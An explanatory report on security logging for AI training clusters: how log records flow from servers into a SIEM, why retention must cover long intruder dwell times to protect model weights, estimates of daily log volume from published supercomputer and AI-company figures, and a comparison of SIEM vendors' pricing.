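# Security logging in large AI training clusters: volume, cost, retention and sampling

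## What cluster logs are and what they are used for

Security logging is the recording of activity on computers so that people can notice an intrusion or work out afterwards what an intruder did. The machines in a large AI training cluster produce more log data than the operator can afford to keep searchable, so the operator has to choose which records to keep, for how long and in what form. A trained model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. Intruders who work for a government can stay unnoticed for months, and if the records of their first day are gone by the time anyone looks, nobody may ever establish how they got in. The central question about logging at this scale is whether cost leads operators to lose those records too early.

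### The parts of a cluster and what they record

A training cluster is a large group of servers that work together on one computation. Most of the servers hold graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the training arithmetic. A program called the job scheduler assigns jobs to servers. A storage system holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. A fast network links the GPU servers to each other and to storage, and a slower one carries maintenance traffic. Administrators usually connect through a bastion host, a gateway server with extra protection. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a system into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. The guide covers supercomputers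 in general, but AI training clusters have the same structure. The security controls for these systems that Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) completed for NIST in May 2026 explicitly cover AI training.

The estimates in this report are for a hypothetical reference cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. Both numbers are assumptions and don't describe any particular company's cluster.

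Telemetry is all the data that machines report about themselves: logs, numeric metrics and network records. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a set of entries, each describing one event, or observable occurrence, on a machine. A security log is a record that helps someone detect or reconstruct an intrusion. Every part of the cluster produces security logs, mixed in with a lot of health and performance data.

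| Part of the cluster | Health and performance data | Security logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | Temperature, power draw, GPU load, memory errors | Logins, process starts, changes of privilege |
| Job scheduler | Queue lengths, waiting times | Which account ran which job, on which servers, and when |
| Storage | Throughput, disk failures | File reads, changes and deletions; changes of permissions |
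| Networks | Link errors, traffic counters | Flow records, firewall decisions, lookups of internet names |
| Access and management servers | Processor load, service uptime | Logins through the bastion host, administrators' commands, configuration changes |

A flow record is a summary of one network connection: its endpoints, ports, times and byte counts, without its content.

Operational monitoring alone can produce a large volume of data. On Summit, a supercomputer with 27,756 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, power and temperature monitoring produced 460,000 readings a second, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). Hardly any of those readings would help trace an intruder.

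Some logs belong in more than one column of the table. For example, the scheduler on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, records the user, project, submission time and completion time of every job, and a second data set maps each job to the servers that ran it. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) uses these records to study energy. An investigator would use the same records to find out whose job was running on a server when something odd happened there. Keeping only the logs from the security team's own tools is therefore not enough.

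GPU servers often exchange data by direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory. Guo and colleagues warn that this traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, in which case the kernel's logs would presumably not record it. They also point out that, depending on the configuration, root (full administrator's rights) on one compute server may amount to root across the whole system. A login on any of the 12,500 servers can then matter as much as a login on a management server.

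### One login record, from server to deletion

Suppose that at 10:40 on 3 February an engineer's account logs in to server 7,311 of the reference cluster. The login program writes one line recording the time, the server's name, the account, the network address the connection came from, the cryptographic key used to open the session, and the fact that the login succeeded.

At first, the only copy of the log line is on the machine that the person has just logged in to. An intruder who gains administrator's rights there can erase it, which is one reason the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) recommends central collection. Some cluster servers have no disk, so the line exists there only in memory. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the public draft of the controls that NIST completed a year later,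 notes that these servers have no local storage to hold logs during an outage of the central logging service.

A collector, a small program on the server, picks up the log line and sends it over the maintenance network. This uses processor time on machines that the operator bought for training. If the collector has crashed or was never installed, the line isn't sent. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that has twelve servers managing its accounts but collectors on only ten of them, which leaves a blind spot at the other two.

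Thousands of collectors writing directly to one database would overwhelm it, so engineers put a queue in between to hold bursts of data until the systems behind it catch up. Polaris sends its telemetry through Kafka, a widely used queue. *MPCDF HPC Performance Monitoring System* (2019), which describes monitoring at a Max Planck Society computing centre in Germany, mentions intermediate relay servers, one for each "island" of a large machine. The operator pays for the queue's servers and disks, and the queue can hold only so much. Guo and colleagues warn in the 2025 draft that log volume in these systems can grow quickly and without notice, and that a parallel job may log the same event many times. If 12,500 servers report one storage fault at once, the queue can overflow, and login records can be lost along with the duplicate fault messages.

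The next step is routing, in which software sends each record to a destination according to rules that engineers have written. Filtering and sampling, two ways to reduce log volume, usually happen at this step. Filtering drops, trims or reroutes logs by a fixed rule about their content or source. For example, a rule might discard every debugging message or remove a field that nobody reads. Sampling keeps only a fraction of the records of one kind. The choice may be random, or it may depend on a hash, a function that turns a value such as an account name into a number. Hashing the account name ensures that all of an account's records are kept or dropped together.

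Filtering and random sampling both save money by deliberately discarding data before the expensive step. An engineer can read a filter's rule and know what is missing, but if the operator keeps one login in ten at random, nobody can tell afterwards whether the discarded logins included one that mattered.

The surviving records go into a SIEM (security information and event management), a system that collects logs, searches them and raises alerts. Engineers call this step ingest, and it is usually where the vendor charges by the gigabyte. During ingest, software parses each line, splitting it into named fields. Different sources use different names for the same field. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions "src_ip" and "sourceAddress", which both hold the address that a connection came from. If the parser puts the address in the wrong field, the operator still pays to store the record,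 but a search for that address will miss it. Wrong clocks also cause errors. If a server's clock runs an hour fast, a login it records will appear to come after events that the login caused.

The SIEM then indexes the record. An index is a lookup structure, like the one at the back of a book, that lets a query for one account return quickly without reading every line. The index needs its own storage and computing power. While it exists, the record is in searchable storage, also called hot storage, where analysts can query logs at once. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum to US federal agencies, counts storage as searchable only if alert rules and analysis can work on the data without further preparation.

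After some weeks or months, the operator moves the record to retrievable storage, also called cold storage. This is cheaper, but analysts must restore the logs or scan them slowly before they can use them. The move can also lose detail, particularly if someone decides to archive daily totals instead of the original lines. Detail can also be lost if the operator keeps only the SIEM's version of the record. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that in August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cautioned against letting the SIEM become the system of record, since whatever it altered during ingest may then be the only lasting copy. The operator can avoid this by sending an untouched copy to cheap storage at the routing step and giving the SIEM only what it needs.

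Finally, the operator deletes the record. The retention period is the time from a log's creation to its deletion, across both kinds of storage. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Both periods start when the log is created, so the minimum retention period is twelve months, not eighteen. The memorandum doesn't bind private AI companies, but it is a useful point of comparison.

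### Detection and reconstruction

The login record can serve two purposes, which favor different designs for the whole pipeline. Vought distinguishes monitoring a network in real time from investigating a known or suspected compromise. For short, these are detection and reconstruction.

Detection depends on recent data. A typical rule raises an alert when an account reaches a storage server without passing through the bastion host. To be useful, the record has to arrive within minutes and with its fields intact, because a day later the files may already have been stolen. Older records help mostly by showing what normal activity looks like. Collecting more data can make detection worse. The Australian Signals Directorate describes security teams that miss real incidents because they receive too many false alarms, and says that collecting too much data is a more common error than collecting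 too little.

Reconstruction, unlike detection, depends more on detail than on speed. Investigators want to know which identity acted, from which address, which files it read or changed, when it gained new privileges, how much data it took and how it got in, all of which are on Vought's list of what agencies' logs must be able to establish. Waiting a day for an archive is only a nuisance in an inquiry that lasts weeks. Missing detail is a much bigger problem, because nobody knows in advance which field of which record will matter. This makes summaries a problem mainly for reconstruction, while late data mainly affects detection. According to Help Net Security's summary of CISA's advice, a fully connected log source can still fail in a real incident if its data comes late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or consists of summaries that prove inadequate when an analyst starts to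 investigate.

The login of 3 February could have been the start of a theft. In this scenario, an intruder had stolen the engineer's key. No sensible rule would have raised an alert, because the account was right, the key was valid, the hour was normal and the connection came through the bastion host. In March the intruder used the engineer's rights to create a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. On 20 June the intruder used that account to copy a checkpoint out of the cluster. On 3 October an outsider told the company that its model was for sale.

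Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and its detection. Here it is 242.

The investigators work backwards. Storage logs show that the service account read the checkpoint in June, and management logs show that the engineer's account created the service account in March. They list every login by the engineer's account, ask the engineer about each one, and find a login at 10:40 on 3 February, when the engineer was on a plane. The record of that login was useless for detection on the day the server wrote it, but it contains an address that leads them to a test machine in the office, where they find a copy of the stolen key. Now they know how the intruder got in, which servers the key could open and which eight months of file access they have to check.

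With a retention period of 90 days, the oldest surviving record on 3 October would date from 5 July. The records of the login, the creation of the service account and the copying of the checkpoint would be gone. The investigators would have a service account of unknown origin, and they could not rule out that other models had been taken by the same route. Under Vought's minimum periods, the login record would have left searchable storage in early August, but the investigators could still restore it.

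The condition for keeping the record of entry is simple. Let *R* be the retention period, *D* the dwell time and *h* the number of days between the discovery and the moment when someone switches off automatic deletion. The record survives if

*R* ≥ *D* + *h*.

People forget the last term, the time it takes to stop deletion, which continues while the lawyers and engineers hold their first meetings. If this company needed ten days to stop it, it would have to keep logs for at least 252 days.

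Threat hunting combines elements of both uses. Analysts search existing logs for traces of an intruder that no alert has caught, often because another victim has just published an address or file name that the attackers used. Suppose that in May another victim had published the address of a server to which the test machine had been sending data since January. A search of old flow records would have led the company to the test machine a month before the checkpoint left. The company would have needed the winter's records, preferably in searchable storage, because analysts without firm evidence of an intrusion are unlikely to restore months of archives each time a new list of addresses comes out.

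## How many terabytes a day a training cluster logs

Most of the cost of logging depends on volume, so an operator has to estimate volume before choosing a retention period. AI companies publish few figures on what their training clusters log, and most of those figures cover either performance data or a whole company. Government supercomputer centres have published more, but their users do rather different work.

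### What supercomputer centres have measured

*Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, by Shin, Osborne and colleagues, gives the most detailed public breakdown. It describes the monitoring system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs the Frontier supercomputer and used to run Summit. The system handles 4.2 to 4.5 terabytes (TB) a day for the whole centre. The streams that the paper lists separately add up to about 3.88 TB a day.

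| Stream | GB a day | Share of listed streams |
|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 3,300 | 85% |
| Power and temperature of compute servers | 537 | 14% |
| Interconnect (the fast network) | 32 | 0.8% |
| Syslog and events | 8.64 | 0.2% |
| Storage software on compute servers | 2 | 0.05% |
| Three smaller streams, including the job scheduler's | 0.36 | 0.01% |

Syslog is the standard text format Linux machines use to report events, and investigators would normally look there for logins. It makes up 0.2% of the data, so storing it appears to cost almost nothing. An operator who saw only this table might decide to keep all security logs for a decade.

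I would be wary of that conclusion, starting with the number itself.

The figure of 8.64 GB a day is probably a rounded estimate, since it equals exactly 100 kB a second. In *STREAM*, Adamson, Osborne and colleagues measured the laboratory's individual streams in May 2023 and found far more. Summit's syslog alone averaged a little under 1 MB a second, or about 84 GB a day. A Frontier stream named HPCMLOG, apparently the logs that the machine's management software collects, added 333 GB a day.

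Adamson and colleagues' totals also need care because they are inconsistent. Their abstract gives 1.3 TB and 300 million messages a day, but the average write rate in the body of the paper, 72 MB a second, works out at 6.2 TB a day. The message rates for their two main groups of sources add up to about 20 billion messages a day. The higher figures look more reliable, because the seven largest streams alone come to about 5.4 TB a day. On that basis, Summit's syslog and HPCMLOG made up nearly 7% of the data. The share of ordinary system logs at the same laboratory is 0.2% in the other paper.

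The storage data may also contain security evidence. The largest stream Adamson and colleagues measured, at about 3.9 TB a day, traces the requests that servers send to Frontier's file system. *GUIDE* (Vazhkudai, Miller and colleagues, 2017) describes how an older Oak Ridge file system tagged each request with the number of the job that made it, so the laboratory could count how much data each job read and wrote. Engineers collected these counts to find slow disks, but an investigator could also use them to spot a small job that had read several terabytes, though not to identify the files. Oak Ridge's security staff already use the shared monitoring system. Shin and colleagues mention an in-house tool that looks for suspicious combinations of network availability, system state and user behaviour.

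A bigger problem is that neither paper lists a stream of process records or flow records. An open science machine may need fewer of these records than the cluster of a company whose model weights are worth stealing, and it may also have less activity to record. Each job starts processes, reads files and opens network connections. Titan, Oak Ridge's main machine in 2017, ran about 500 jobs a day on 18,688 servers. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of training job startup times, reported more than 28,000 jobs submitted in one week on a single company cluster, or about 4,000 a day.

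A second measurement comes from Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, which has 10,624 servers with six GPUs each. *Harvesting, Processing, Storing data from HPCM systems* (Lenard, Pershey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aurora sends about one gigabit of monitoring data a second to a central system. That is 10.8 TB a day, or about 1 GB per server. At the same rate per server, the reference cluster would produce 12.7 TB a day. The figure combines logs with metrics, so it doesn't show how much is security data, but it is a good check on any estimate of the total.

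### What AI companies have published

The best measurement from an AI training cluster covers only metrics. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 63 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which a group of companies used to train a language model with 102 billion parameters. Monitoring software collected about 751 kinds of metric every 30 seconds, including GPU temperature, memory errors and network counters. This produced 126 GB of uncompressed data in 55 days, or about 36 MB per server per day. At that rate, the 12,500 servers of the reference cluster would produce 455 GB a day.

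Finer measurements take up much more space. *Mycroft* (2025) describes a ByteDance system that traces data exchanges between GPUs to find the faulty machine that is holding up the others. A job on 10,000 GPUs produces about 3 TB of traces a day, which ByteDance deletes after one day. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would produce about 30 TB a day.

These traces are somewhat useful for security because they include start and end times, byte counts and the network cards at both ends, much like a flow record, and cover traffic that may bypass the operating system's kernel. However, they come from the communication library that training programs use, so they would not show data that an intruder moved with other software.

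Training programs also write their own text logs. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 failed training jobs on a large cloud company's platform. The jobs used an average of 941 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and produced an average of 16.92 GB of logs each, because every process in a job writes a separate log. At the same rate per accelerator, a job on 100,000 GPUs would produce about 1.8 TB in total. Jiang and colleagues also mention jobs that produce several terabytes a day.

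Some teams record less than they would like because collecting the data slows down training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that one training iteration on 4,096 GPUs generates nearly 6 million metric messages. Gathering them in the main training loop would have roughly doubled the time per iteration, so the team moved the work to a separate server. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that collecting metrics from about 6,000 GPUs took around 15 seconds per step. Recording only every hundredth step made the delay tolerable, and a purpose-built system later let the team record every tenth. Nearly all of this data concerns the health of the model and would be little use to an investigator.

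#### OpenAI's 9 petabytes a day

The largest figure from a frontier developer is OpenAI's, at over 9 petabytes (9,000 TB) of logs a day, about 2,000 times Oak Ridge's volume. It comes from *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a 2025 case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software organisation.

The 9 PB a day covers all of OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a training cluster. ClickHouse (2025), whose database OpenAI uses for its logs, lists the sources as model research, ChatGPT and the service that sells other businesses access to its models. When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, its log volume rose by 50% overnight, which would be hard to explain if training produced most of the logs. If the reference cluster produced all 9 PB, each server would have to write 720 GB of logs a day, about 700 times what an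 Aurora server sends.

It is also hard to tell how many distinct events the 9 PB represents. OpenAI samples its log lines, and the case study doesn't say whether the total is from before or after sampling. Some workloads were also sending their logs to two stores. The figure is probably out of date, because ClickHouse reported growth of more than 20% a month in mid-2025, which would multiply the volume by about nine in a year.

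#### Character.AI's 450 petabytes a month

ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025) puts Character.AI's raw logs at an even larger 450 PB a month, in 300 trillion lines, which would be 15 PB a day. Character.AI runs chatbots for millions of users and has "4,000+ servers". ClickHouse is its database supplier.

The figure looks doubtful. With 4,000 servers, each one would have to write about 29,000 lines (43 MB) a second, which the hardware could manage. But ClickHouse also says the service handles thousands of queries a second, and even at 10,000, each query would have to generate more than 11,000 log lines.

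The figure of 300 trillion may come from multiplying the lines Character.AI keeps by its sampling rate. The company keeps about 50 billion lines a month. Around 60% of its logs, or 30 billion lines, come from what ClickHouse calls backbone services, and the company keeps one in 10,000 of those services' routine messages. Multiplying 30 billion by 10,000 gives exactly 300 trillion. If the figure was calculated this way, it is too high, because Character.AI keeps all errors and warnings. If half of the 30 billion kept lines were errors and warnings, the raw volume would be about half as large.

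Character.AI keeps 50 billion log lines a month. At the 1,500 bytes per line implied by ClickHouse's figures, that is about 2.5 TB a day before compression, less than Oak Ridge handles. Character.AI's servers run a product and don't train models, so this figure is only a loose comparison.

### An estimate for the reference cluster

Since no published total fits, an operator has to build one from the bottom up. For each type of record, the daily volume in bytes is

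*V* = *N* × *r* × *b* × 86,400,

where *N* is the number of servers, *r* is the average number of events per server per second, *b* is the average size of a record in bytes, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose each of the 12,500 servers in the reference cluster writes 50 process records a second, at 500 bytes each. Together they write 312.5 MB a second, which is 27 TB a day.

The table below applies the formula to five types of record, using measured rates where they exist. The rates for system logs and storage requests are Adamson and colleagues' measurements divided by the approximate number of servers in each machine (4,600 in Summit and 9,400 in Frontier).

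| Type of record | Low case, per server | TB a day | High case, per server | TB a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and login logs | 0.47 a second, 450 bytes | 0.23 | 1 a second, 410 bytes | 0.44 | Measured on Summit (low) and Frontier (high) |
| Process records | 1 a second, 500 bytes | 0.54 | 50 a second, 500 bytes | 27 | Assumed |
| Flow records | 2 a second, 200 bytes | 0.43 | 50 a second, 200 bytes | 10.8 | Assumed |
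| Storage access | 1 a second, 400 bytes | 0.43 | 12 a second, 400 bytes | 5.2 | Assumed (low); measured on Frontier's file system (high) |
| **Security logs, total** | | **1.6** | | **43** | |
| GPU and server metrics | Every 30 seconds | 0.45 | Every second | 13.6 | Measured by Lablup (low); the same data 30 times as often (high) |
| **All telemetry in the table** | | **2.1** | | **57** | |

The cluster would produce between 1.6 and 43 TB of security logs a day. At Aurora's rate, it would produce 12.7 TB a day of logs and metrics together, which is within the range for all telemetry. Security logs make up about three quarters of the total in both cases, compared with 0.2% in Oak Ridge's breakdown. The share is higher mainly because the table includes process and flow records and counts storage requests as security logs.

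Process records, the only type without a published measurement, account for nearly two thirds of the gap between the low and high cases. The low case assumes that servers spend weeks on one training job. Such a job starts a few processes on each server and leaves them running, so most new processes come from health checks and maintenance scripts. In the high case, the servers also run short experiments, software builds and tests of models that write and execute code, which can all start many brief processes. Each extra process record per server per second adds 0.54 TB a day.

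The estimate depends as much on the assumed record size as on the rate. Oak Ridge's system messages average 400 to 450 bytes, so 500 bytes is reasonable for a short process record. But the command that launches a training job can include dozens of settings, and a record containing the full command may be several times longer. At 1,500 bytes per record, the high case for process records alone would be 81 TB a day.

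The figure for flow records is also a guess. It covers the maintenance and storage networks but not the traffic between GPUs, which ordinary flow-recording software may not capture. The figure for storage access is measured, but it comes from Frontier's traces of requests to the file system, and a log of which user opened which file could be smaller or much larger.

An operator can replace most of these assumptions with measurements within a week or two. Engineers could turn on process and flow recording on a few hundred servers, including some that run experiments and some that run long training jobs, and count the records before filtering. They would need both the average rate, which determines the storage bill, and the peak rate, which determines how large the queue must be.

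The table leaves out the job scheduler because its logs are small. On Titan, each job had four records, and a job that filled the whole machine produced records of about 4 MB each because they listed every server. A cluster running 4,000 jobs a day, as in *BootSeer*, would log only 64 GB a day if every job left records that large. Most jobs are much smaller, and Oak Ridge's scheduler stream comes to 11 MB a day.

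### What makes the volume jump

Those estimates are for an ordinary day. A single changed setting can produce more data than everything in the table. *EROICA* (2025), a paper on finding performance problems in training jobs, reports that full profiling, which times every function a program runs, produces about 100 MB a second per GPU. At that rate, one eight-GPU server would produce 69 TB a day, more than the high case for the entire cluster. Engineers normally profile a program for short periods and keep the results out of the SIEM, but a debug setting left on by mistake can send a smaller surge of data through the same collectors as the login records. Character.AI's reliability engineer told ClickHouse that sending debug logs at the company's scale would be "insane."

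Engineers still have a good reason to turn on debug messages, which can help explain why a training job failed. In the logs of 100 failed jobs, Jiang and colleagues found that 8.5% of the lines that pointed to the cause were debug messages.

Failures also produce bursts of logs. All the GPUs in a large training job work in step, so one broken GPU can stop the whole job, and every process may then report an error. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. If one job fills the reference cluster and each of its 100,000 processes writes 100 kB of error messages per failure, each failure adds 10 GB. At 48 failures a day, that adds 480 GB, slightly more than the high case for all system and login logs. The 100 kB is an assumption, but a reasonable one. When ByteDance's system detects a problem, for example, it automatically saves a list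 of the functions that each process was running.

Syslog traffic from Oak Ridge's Summit averaged 2,160 messages a second in May 2023 and peaked at 9,660, about four and a half times the average. Adamson and colleagues designed their system to absorb short bursts during failures, though they don't attribute this peak to a failure.

After a failure, the job has to restart, and every server starts new processes, opens new connections and reads files again. Lablup's cluster made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 series, with a median of 11 minutes between attempts. Restarts add little to daily volume. If each one creates 200 process records on each server of the reference cluster, it adds 2.5 million records, or 1.25 GB, and a cluster that restarted every 11 minutes all day would add only about 160 GB. However, the 2.5 million records from a restart may arrive within a minute or so, which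 strains the queue.

Sending the same logs more than once can inflate volume for months. At OpenAI, different teams had installed several log collectors on the same servers, and some workloads sent every line to two stores, which doubled the volume of those logs without adding information. Duplication also makes published totals hard to compare, because the same data can be counted several times as it moves through a pipeline. Oak Ridge's central queue takes in 72 MB a second, but its total traffic is about 300 MB a second, including copies between machines and reads by other systems.

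Per-file access records may be the hardest source of growth to control, since investigators need them to find out which files an intruder copied. Their number depends on how engineers pack the training data. If each of the 100,000 processes in a job opens one large file a minute, access records of 400 bytes add up to 58 GB a day. If the same data is stored in small files and each process opens ten a second, the total is about 35 TB a day. An engineer who repacks small files into large ones to speed up training could cut the volume of these records by a factor of 600, and the opposite change could raise it by as much, even if nobody changes a logging setting.

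## What it costs to send logs to a SIEM

The cost of sending a terabyte of logs to a SIEM depends heavily on the vendor. Some vendors charge by the gigabyte, while others charge by events, computing power or machines. Even among those that charge by the gigabyte, published prices differ more than tenfold.

### What vendors count

Microsoft, Google, Elastic and Splunk all offer pricing by the gigabyte ingested. Splunk calls this its "legacy metric" and says customers can add users and run more searches at no extra charge. Under this pricing, customers save money by sending fewer bytes, which gives engineers a reason to shorten long records. The full command that started each process is the obvious candidate in a training cluster because it can triple the size of a record, but an investigator would badly want to read it.

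IBM prices its QRadar system by events per second, according to Vendor Pricing Benchmark, a price comparison site, so a 200-byte flow record costs as much as a 4 MB scheduler record. Removing fields from records doesn't lower the price, and sources that write many tiny records become expensive. In the reference cluster's high case, flow records make up a quarter of the bytes but 44% of the events. The per-second limit also has to allow for bursts. Restarting a job that fills the cluster could add about 42,000 process records a second for a minute, compared with an average of 56,000 events of all kinds a second in the low case.

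Splunk also sells by computing power, measured in virtual compute units that each combine processing, memory and input/output capacity. The number of units a customer needs depends on its daily volume and the number and complexity of its searches. Splunk recommends this method for data that people rarely search, which describes flow records most of the time. Threat hunting becomes expensive, though, because comparing a year of flow records with a new list of attackers' addresses takes a lot of computing power. Alert rules that search the logs every few minutes also use computing power.

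Splunk charges per server for its monitoring products, with no limit on how much data each server sends. It doesn't list this option for its SIEM, but at the monitoring products' starting price of $15 per server per month, covering the reference cluster would cost $2.25 million a year, whether the servers sent 1.6 TB a day or 43 TB. Pricing per server suits a company with a few servers that send a lot of data better than one with thousands that each send little. It also gives customers a reason to leave some servers out, which is dangerous when an attacker with root access to one server may effectively have it on all of them. Elastic, which sells a SIEM built on its search engine, dropped its per-endpoint fees in March 2026.

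A customer can commit to a daily volume in return for a lower price per gigabyte. The full commitment is billed even on quiet days, so customers with steady volumes gain the most. For the same reason, a team that has committed to 1,000 GB a day and sends 800 GB saves nothing by dropping more logs, and could send another 200 GB at no extra charge.

### Microsoft Sentinel's list prices

Microsoft Sentinel is a SIEM that runs in the Azure cloud. Its main service level, the analytics tier, supports real-time alerts and includes 90 days of searchable storage. UnderDefense, a security company, took the East US prices below from Microsoft's pricing page and price database on 20 October 2026. Microsoft counts a gigabyte as one billion bytes.

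| Daily commitment | Price per GB | Saving on pay-as-you-go | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pay-as-you-go) | $4.30 | – | – |
| 100 GB | $2.96 | 31% | $296 |
| 400 GB | $2.59 | 40% | $1,037 |
| 1,000 GB | $2.48 | 42% | $2,480 |
| 2,000 GB | $2.40 | 44% | $4,800 |
| 5,000 GB | $2.31 | 46% | $11,550 |
| 25,000 GB | $2.14 | 50% | $53,450 |
| 50,000 GB | $2.05 | 52% | $102,600 |

Some websites give a pay-as-you-go price of $5.20, which is probably a rounded price for another region. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sentinel Pricing Explained (+ How to Cut Costs)* (2026) gives $4.30 for East US and $5.59 for West US. An early regional table in Infused Innovations' *Pricing for Azure Sentinel is GA* lists $5.16 to $5.22 for the central regions. SIEM Cost Calculator lists $5.20 alongside the East US price of $296 a day for 100 GB, so it seems to have mixed two regions. Microsoft's advertised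 discount of up to 52% also fits a base price of $4.30, since the largest commitment is 52% below $4.30 but 61% below $5.20.

Microsoft bills any volume above a commitment at the commitment's own price per gigabyte. For a daily volume *V* and a commitment of size *T* that costs *P* a day, the daily bill is

*P* × max(1, *V*/*T*).

The smaller of two commitments is therefore often cheaper. A customer that sends 4,300 GB a day would pay $11,550 with a 5,000 GB commitment and $10,320 with a 2,000 GB one. The larger commitment becomes cheaper only above about 4,800 GB a day. Starting low carries little risk, since Microsoft lets customers raise a commitment at any time but makes them wait 31 days to reduce it.

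Microsoft also sells a cheaper data lake tier for logs that don't need to trigger alerts. *Microsoft Sentinel data lake pricing (preview)* (Gonzalez, 2025) listed an ingestion price of $0.05 per gigabyte, which was unchanged in October 2026. Microsoft also charges $0.10 per gigabyte to process everything that enters the lake. Charbel Nemnom's *Master Log Tiering With Microsoft Sentinel data lake* therefore recommends budgeting $0.15 per gigabyte, not including storage and queries.

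Some logs are free or discounted, but few of them come from training servers. Microsoft doesn't charge for audit logs from Azure and Office 365. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 GB a day of its own audit logs without counting them, and Splunk counts eligible data from Cisco equipment at half its volume. Customers of Microsoft's Defender for Servers Plan 2 get a free allowance of 500 MB per server per day, but only for certain kinds of data, such as Windows firewall logs and alerts from Microsoft's own products. Across 12,500 servers, the allowance would be 6.25 TB a day, more than the total volume in the low case, but most of the process and flow records from a Linux cluster would probably not qualify.

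### Three volumes at these prices

The table applies Sentinel's prices to Oak Ridge's syslog, Oak Ridge's whole monitoring stream, and the reference cluster's security logs. The last two columns use the cheapest option for each volume.

| Case | GB a day | Pay-as-you-go, per day | Cheapest option, per day | Cheapest option, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, syslog only | 8.64 | $37 | $37 | $13,600 |
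| Oak Ridge, whole stream | 4,300 | $18,490 | $10,320 | $3.8 million |
| Reference cluster, low case | 1,600 | $6,880 | $3,968 | $1.4 million |
| Reference cluster, high case | 43,000 | $184,900 | $91,934 | $33.6 million |

Sending Oak Ridge's syslog to a SIEM would cost $37 a day, too little to give anyone a financial reason to drop it. But the laboratory's other published log volumes are much higher. Summit's syslog and Frontier's HPCMLOG stream together came to 417 GB a day, which would cost about $395,000 a year. The operator would probably still pay that, but would have to justify it.

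Storage performance data would account for most of the cost of sending Oak Ridge's whole stream to a SIEM. Some of that data could help an investigator, but indexing all of it for real-time alerts at more than $2 a gigabyte would waste money.

The reference cluster's bill is more sensitive to the amount of detail in each record. If process records in the high case contained full commands and averaged 1,500 bytes instead of 500, the cluster would send 97 TB of security logs a day, and its annual bill would rise from $33.6 million to $72.7 million. Under QRadar's pricing method, the bill would not change because the number of events would stay the same.

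The high case, $33.6 million, is modest compared with the cost of the cluster. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost about $1.75 billion a year, so the high case adds 1.9% and the low case less than 0.1%. But the security team would probably have to pay for it from its own budget, where $33.6 million could easily be the largest item.

Large customers rarely pay list price, so these figures are best read as an upper bound on the cost of ingest in East US. Microsoft offers discounts of 8% to 25% to customers who buy a year's use in advance, and refers customers to its sales staff for custom quotes. With a 25% discount on everything, the high case would still cost about $25 million a year. The size of larger private discounts is generally unknown. Longer retention and the salaries of the people who read the alerts are extra, and other regions can cost more.

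### Splunk, Google and Elastic

Splunk asks customers to request a quote for its SIEM. CostBench's *All Splunk Cloud Plans & Pricing*, from a site that collects software prices, lists $8,100 a year for 5 GB a day and $24,000 for 20 GB, or $4.44 and $3.29 per gigabyte. These are close to Sentinel's prices for small customers, but Splunk hasn't confirmed them, and they are a poor guide to what it would charge for 43 TB a day. Splunk says it gives volume discounts and charges for extra data only when a customer consistently exceeds its purchased capacity. It therefore wouldn't charge extra for a one-day surge of debug messages, whereas Microsoft would.

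Google's SIEM is part of Google Security Operations. Google Cloud's *Google Security Operations (SecOps)* says the price depends on ingestion and tells customers to contact the sales team. Customers buy gigabytes in advance and pay a negotiated rate for any excess, according to Google Cloud's *Understand your billing*. The standard list price applies only if a contract expires before the customer renews it.

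Google's subscription includes twelve months of searchable storage, compared with 90 days for Sentinel. A Sentinel customer who wants a full year must pay extra for the other nine months. Google could therefore be the better deal, even at a slightly higher price per gigabyte, for an operator worried about intruders who go undetected for months.

Elastic's published prices are far lower than Microsoft's. Its more complete package costs as little as $0.11 per gigabyte ingested, plus $0.019 per month for each gigabyte kept. At those prices, the reference cluster's high case would cost $1.7 million a year for ingestion and $0.9 million a year for 90-day retention. The highest level of support adds 15%, bringing the total to about $3.0 million a year, or one eleventh of Sentinel's list price.

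The real gap is probably smaller. Elastic's prices vary by volume and it advertises the lowest ones, so the comparison is between Elastic's lowest price and Microsoft's highest. It also assumes that Elastic bills for exactly the bytes the servers send, although parsing and enrichment usually add fields to a record. But even if Elastic's true cost were three times as high, it would be $9 million, and an operator who looked only at Sentinel would greatly overestimate the cost of the high case.

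### Running one's own platform

OpenAI built its own log platform. Sending its 9 PB of logs a day to Sentinel would cost $6.7 billion a year at the lowest list price. No vendor would expect OpenAI to pay that, but prices on this scale give a company of that size a reason to look for an alternative. CNCF reports that OpenAI is bringing more of this work in-house to spend less on outside suppliers, and that its team has grown from seven or eight engineers to 16. The team serves engineers throughout the company and isn't a security team.

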